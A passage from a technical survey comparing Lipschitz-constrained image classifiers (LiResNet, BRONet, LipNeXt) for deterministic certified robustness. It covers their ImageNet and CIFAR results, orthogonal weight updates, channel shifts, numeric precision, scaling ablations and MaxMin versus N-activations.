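The sum is also a convolution. Its kernel is the original kernel with 1 added at the centre for each channel, so the power method can estimate the norm of the whole block directly. A MaxMin activation follows each block.

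On ImageNet, the first layer cuts the image into patches of 14 × 14 pixels and turns them into a 16 × 16 grid with 588 channels. The twelve blocks that follow therefore work on a grid no larger than the one LiResNet uses for CIFAR-10. The network produced the first deterministic certification result on ImageNet. It can certify all 50,000 validation images in less than a minute, whereas studies of randomized smoothing usually test 1% of them. The certified accuracy reported for smoothing on ImageNet is still higher at the same radius.

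The successor in Hu and colleagues' *Recipe* paper adds the eight dense layers described earlier and 2 million generated images. BRONet keeps the dense layers but uses BRO in eight of its convolutional layers. It also shrinks the feature map with a fixed layer that outputs the l2 norm of each patch, instead of a learned layer, and it trains with logit annealing.

### LipNeXt: orthogonal updates and shifts

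LipNeXt, from Hu and colleagues, has no parameter transformation and no convolutions in its blocks. Its weights are square orthogonal matrices, and the optimizer moves them from one orthogonal matrix to another:

$$X\leftarrow X\exp(\Delta).$$

Here $\Delta$ is a skew-symmetric matrix computed from the gradient and scaled by the learning rate. As in SOC, the exponential is orthogonal, so the product is too. SOC has to rebuild its weights at every step from free parameters that are not small, whereas a single LipNeXt update is small, so a few terms of the series are enough. LipNeXt computes $I+\Delta+\tfrac12\Delta^2$ if the Frobenius norm of $\Delta$ is below 0.05, adds one or two terms for larger updates, and uses the full exponential when the norm is 1 or more. This adds at most five matrix multiplications per update.

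Shortening the series to two terms after the identity leaves a small error. An eigenvalue $i\lambda$ of $\Delta$ becomes $1+i\lambda-\lambda^2/2$, whose absolute value is $\sqrt{1+\lambda^4/4}$ instead of 1. When $\Delta$ has a norm of 0.05, this is a stretch of at most two parts in ten million. An ImageNet epoch has about 1,250 updates at a batch size of 1,024, so the error per matrix could reach 0.024%, and a network with 64 such matrices could exceed its Lipschitz limit by 1.6%. LipNeXt therefore resets all singular values to 1 at the end of each epoch, an operation that LOT approximates at every training step.

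A second stabilizer, Lookahead, moves the weights halfway back towards an earlier version every few steps. Averaging two orthogonal matrices does not give an orthogonal one, so LipNeXt sums the updates made since the earlier version, halves the total and applies it to the earlier weights. On CIFAR-10, CRA at 36/255 fell from 73.2 to 72.3 without the reset and to 72.4 without Lookahead.

Orthogonal matrices mix the channels at one position, but the network also has to combine information from neighbouring positions. LipNeXt does this by moving some channels by one pixel. A sixteenth of the channels moves up, a sixteenth down, a sixteenth left and a sixteenth right, while the rest stay where they are. The complete block is

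$$Z=\sigma\big(MR^\top S(R(X+p))+b\big),$$

where $S$ is the shift, $R$ and $M$ are orthogonal matrices, $p$ is a learned marker for each position and $\sigma$ is the activation. The matrix $R$ lets each block shift a different mixture of channels. Without the shift, $R^\top R$ would cancel out.

Hu and colleagues justify the shift with a theorem about convolutions that treat each channel separately and wrap around the edges. Such a convolution preserves all distances only if its kernel has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1, which makes it a shift. In one dimension, a kernel that preserves length must be perpendicular to every shifted copy of itself. If it had several non-zero entries, it could be shifted until only the first and last of them overlapped, and their product would have to be zero although neither is zero.

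The theorem holds only if the image is wide enough to prevent other overlaps around the edge, a condition the paper omits. On an image three pixels wide, the kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) also preserves length. The theorem does hold for small kernels on feature maps of ordinary size.

CRA on CIFAR-10 dropped by almost 20 points, to 53.6, when no channels were shifted, and to 67.4 when all of them were. Hu and colleagues suspect that shifting every channel removes information about absolute position. Removing the position marker $p$ lowered CRA by 1.1 points, which supports this explanation.

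### Certified accuracy on the full dataset

The table shows results at 36/255. *LipNeXt* measured the speeds, which are in minutes per epoch on one machine with eight H100 GPUs. The 2-billion-parameter network trained on two such machines, so its time is converted to the equivalent for one machine.

| System | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | CRA 36/255 | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
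| LiResNet | 51M | no | 45.6 | 35.0 | 5.3 |
| LiResNet with dense layers, retrained | 98M | no | 47.3 | 35.3 | – |
| LiResNet with dense layers | 83M | yes | 49.0 | 38.3 | – |
| BRONet | 86M | no | 49.3 | 37.6 | 10.5 |
| BRONet | 86M | yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | – |
| LipNeXt | 1B | no | 55.9 | 40.3 | 8.9 |
| LipNeXt | 2B | no | 57.0 | 41.2 | 17.8 |

The size of the first network is uncertain. *LipNeXt* lists 51 million parameters, but *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* lists 86 million alongside the same scores.

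At this radius, BRONet trained with generated images has higher certified accuracy than the LipNeXt network with 1 billion parameters, which is about twelve times as large but was trained only on real images. The 2-billion network is half a point ahead of BRONet. The *LipNeXt* paper describes its lead as 3%, which holds only without BRONet's result with generated images. Both LipNeXt networks are well ahead in clean accuracy.

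Lai and colleagues trained LiResNet with dense layers and BRONet, each with and without 2 million generated images, and the images raised CRA by 3.1 points in both cases. Without the images, their retrained LiResNet scored only 0.3 points more than the original. Most of the *Recipe* paper's 3.3-point gain on ImageNet therefore probably came from the images and not from the dense layers, although the dense layers helped a lot on CIFAR-10.

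At radius 1, LiResNet has a CRA of 14.2% and the two LipNeXt networks have 21.1% and 22.4%. Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for this larger radius, and these have lower clean accuracy. The 1-billion-parameter network reaches 40.2% when trained for radius 1, compared with 55.9% when trained for 36/255.

The number of classes explains part of the low scores. In an experiment with subsets of ImageNet, an ordinary network lost about 10% in accuracy when the number of classes rose from 100 to 1,000, while a LiResNet trained for radius 1 lost about 30% in both clean and certified accuracy. More classes mean more decision boundaries, and a certified network has to keep a margin at each of them.

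### How number precision affects speed

LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that covers the same range as 32-bit numbers but keeps only about eight binary digits of precision. GPUs process it much faster than 32-bit numbers, and it halves the memory. LiResNet occasionally produced numeric overflows in this format on ImageNet, so Hu and colleagues had to run it in 32-bit precision. BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers, each made of two 32-bit values, so one entry takes 64 bits, four times as many as in bfloat16.

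LipNeXt is much faster than LiResNet relative to its size. If it uses a 16 × 16 grid, as LiResNet does, its 1-billion-parameter network performs about 275 billion multiply-adds per image, compared with about 9.6 billion in LiResNet's twelve backbone convolutions. Yet an epoch of LipNeXt takes only 1.7 times as long. Precision explains part of this, but large matrix products also use a GPU more fully than small convolutions do, and LiResNet spends time estimating norms.

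LiResNet and BRONet were trained on ImageNet for 400 epochs. At these speeds, 400 epochs would take about 35 hours for LiResNet, 59 for the smaller LipNeXt, 70 for BRONet and 119 for the larger LipNeXt.

Low precision is safe for training, but anyone who relies on the certificate should compute the final matrices and scores in higher precision. In bfloat16, representable values near 10 are about 0.06 apart, which is large compared with the score margin of 0.20 needed for a certificate at 36/255. Rounding can also change the entries of an orthogonal matrix by up to 0.4%, which can push its norm slightly above 1.

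### How LipNeXt scales

To test scaling, Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt on 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes and measured CRA at radius 1.

| What changed | Values | CRA at radius 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Channels, with 32 blocks | 1,024 / 1,456 / 2,048 / 2,896 / 4,096 | 22.9 / 24.5 / 26.2 / 28.2 / 30.0 |
| Blocks, with 2,048 channels | 8 / 16 / 32 / 64 / 128 | 22.4 / 24.7 / 26.2 / 26.9 / 26.8 |
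| Blocks, with 1 billion parameters | 8 / 16 / 32 / 64 / 128 | 28.6 / 29.2 / 30.0 / 29.6 / 28.9 |

Each step in the first row doubles the number of parameters and adds between 1.6 and 2.0 points, and the gains show no sign of shrinking. Extra depth stops helping after 64 blocks. Starting from 32 blocks with 2,048 channels, doubling the parameters by widening the network adds 2.0 points, while doubling them by deepening it adds 0.7.

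The last entries of the second and third rows are the same network, with 128 blocks and 2,048 channels, but their CRA scores are 26.8 and 28.9. The paper does not explain the gap, which could come from an error, different settings or variation between runs. If it comes from variation between runs, the ranking of the depths in the third row would mean little.

LiResNet gained much less from size on the smaller datasets. On CIFAR-10, its CRA at 36/255 rose from 64.6 to 66.9 when width went from 64 to 512 channels, and from 65.5 to 66.9 when depth went from 6 to 36 blocks. On Tiny ImageNet, 24 blocks worked best, but CRA varied by less than a point across the depths tested. These results are consistent with LipNeXt scaling better but do not prove it, because the two designs were tested on different datasets and at different radii.

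### Separating the layer from size and design

Lai and colleagues changed LiResNet into BRONet in three steps on ImageNet, without generated images.

| Change, added to the ones above | Clean | CRA 36/255 | CRA 72/255 | CRA 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet with dense layers | 47.3 | 35.3 | 25.1 | 16.9 |
| Logit annealing | 47.8 | 36.6 | 26.7 | 18.7 |
| Fixed pooling | 48.8 | 37.1 | 26.8 | 18.8 |
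| BRO layers | 49.3 | 37.6 | 27.9 | 19.6 |

BRO adds 0.5 points at 36/255, 1.1 at 72/255 and 0.8 at 108/255. Adding the generated images raises the network's score from 37.6 to 40.7. Of the total rise of 5.4 points, the data accounts for 3.1, the loss for 1.3, and the pooling and the layer for 0.5 each, though making the changes in a different order could have given somewhat different shares. With 50,000 test images, a score has a standard error of about 0.2 points from the choice of images alone, so the layer's half point is small but probably not zero. It is also a conservative estimate of a layer's possible effect, because the network's first seven convolutions are not BRO layers.

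The effects of LipNeXt's individual parts are harder to separate, because its orthogonal matrices, shifts and optimizer only work together. On the smaller datasets, LipNeXt can be compared with BRONet at similar size. All scores below are CRA at 36/255 for models trained without generated images.

| Dataset | BRONet (68M to 75M) | LipNeXt (64M) | LipNeXt (256M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70.6 | 71.2 | 73.2 |
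| CIFAR-100 | 40.2 | 41.3 | 44.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 29.0 | 32.0 | 35.0 |

At similar size, LipNeXt leads by 0.6 to 3.0 points. Quadrupling its size adds another 2.0 to 3.0 points. The two systems use different losses, so not all of the lead at similar size comes from the design.

The full ImageNet results include no LipNeXt of this size, but the 400-class runs allow a rough estimate. In those runs, the 64-million-parameter network scored 7.1 points, or about a quarter, lower than the 1-billion-parameter one. If either the same point drop or the same proportional drop held for all 1,000 classes, a 64-million-parameter LipNeXt would have a CRA of between 14 and 16% at radius 1, compared with 14.2% for LiResNet. Size would then account for at least 5 points of the 1-billion-parameter LipNeXt's 7-point lead. I would not put much weight on the exact figure, but it suggests that LipNeXt's main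 advantage is making very large networks practical.

### Residual blocks and dense layers

Some design changes matter more than any change of layer type. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* compares three kinds of block in 256-channel networks, using the same loss and the same penalty on the estimated norms for each. The table gives CRA at 36/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Blocks | Plain convolutions | Ordinary residual blocks | LiResNet blocks |
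|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64.0 | 60.3 | 65.5 |
| 12 | 59.2 | 60.0 | 66.3 |
| 18 | did not converge | 60.1 | 66.6 |

With twelve blocks, LiResNet scores 7.1 points higher than a network of plain convolutions. Each LiResNet block is a single convolution, so both networks can represent the same functions, and the whole gain comes from easier training. Ordinary residual blocks also train at every depth, but their loose Lipschitz bound keeps them near 60%.

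In the same paper, replacing the blocks of a larger LiResNet with SLL layers lowered CRA from 66.9 to 59.5 on CIFAR-10 and from 38.3 to 30.2 on CIFAR-100. The paper concludes that SLL's published scores come more from the size of its networks than from the layer. In the later comparison by Lai and colleagues, the same swap lowered CRA by only 1.3 points on both datasets. That network had eight extra dense layers and was trained with generated images and a different loss, so a strong design can compensate for most of a layer's weakness.

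The *Recipe* paper by Hu and colleagues starts from a LiResNet that already used generated images and shows how the dense layers and other changes raised its CRA at 36/255.

| Change | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 70.0 | 41.5 |
| Eight dense layers added | 73.4 | 43.6 |
| Cholesky orthogonalization in the layers that shrink the feature map | 74.5 | 44.9 |
| Cholesky orthogonalization, with an added identity, in the eight dense layers | 75.6 | 46.5 |
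| Better generated images and mixing | 78.1 | 50.1 |

Using sixteen dense layers instead of eight would have added only another 0.3 or 0.4 points. The attention used in transformers has no finite Lipschitz constant. A simple substitute, layers that mix information between all positions, changed the scores by at most 0.3 points. The best transformer-like network in the LiResNet paper reached 63.3 on CIFAR-10, about 3 points less than a LiResNet of the same depth and width.

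Hu and colleagues also compared ways of constraining the dense layers while keeping the convolutions fixed.

| Dense layers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Cholesky with added identity | 78.1 | 50.1 |
| Matrix exponential, as in SOC | 78.1 | 49.8 |
| Cayley | 77.2 | 49.1 |
| Regularization | 77.0 | 48.2 |
| Sandwich | 76.1 | 48.3 |
| SLL, corrected | 75.6 | 48.9 |
| AOL | 75.4 | – |

The range is 2.7 points on CIFAR-10, slightly wider than when Lai and colleagues swapped the convolutions. The three orthogonal types lead on both datasets. Regularization does worse here than in convolutions, probably because the power method needs more steps to give a useful gradient for such large matrices. Cholesky and the matrix exponential are equally accurate, but an epoch takes 32 seconds with Cholesky and 51 with the exponential.

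### MaxMin and its alternatives

LipNeXt replaces MaxMin with an activation that takes the absolute value of a fixed share β of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. At β = 0.5, it can represent the same functions as MaxMin. Rotating a pair of values by 45 degrees gives their difference and their sum, each divided by √2. Taking the absolute value of the difference and rotating back gives the maximum and minimum of the pair. The orthogonal matrices before and after the activation can perform both rotations.

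| Activation | CIFAR-10, CRA 36/255 | CIFAR-100, CRA 36/255 |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin | 72.7 | 43.5 |
| β = 0.5 | 72.9 | 43.8 |
| β = 0.75 (default) | 73.2 | 44.1 |
| β = 1 | 72.5 | 43.2 |

The best setting scores about half a point higher than MaxMin. The score falls again at β = 1, possibly because no channel can then pass through unchanged.

*1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* proves that MaxMin cannot represent some very simple functions. Its example is a function that rises with slope 1, falls with slope −1 between −½ and ½, and then rises with slope 1 again. Far from the origin, the values at $x$ and $-x$ differ by $2x-2$, almost the full distance between the two inputs. An absolute value folds the line once, which brings points on opposite ends closer together, and no later 1-Lipschitz layer can restore the lost distance. The proof covers every activation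 made of two linear pieces, so it also applies to LipNeXt's activation.

The N-activation folds the line twice, at two learned points $\theta_{\min}\le\theta_{\max}$:

$$\mathcal N(x)=\begin{cases}x-2\theta_{\min} & x\le\theta_{\min}\\ -x & \theta_{\min}\le x\le\theta_{\max}\\ x-2\theta_{\max} & x\ge\theta_{\max}.\end{cases}$$

Both ends then point in their original directions. With this activation, a network only two units wide can represent any 1-Lipschitz function of one variable with finitely many linear pieces. Prach and Lampert tested it on image classification with AOL, CPL and SOC layers, in a network close to the medium one from the equal-time comparison, and describe it as a competitive replacement for MaxMin. The theorem covers functions of one variable, and greater expressive power does not guarantee higher certified accuracy on images.
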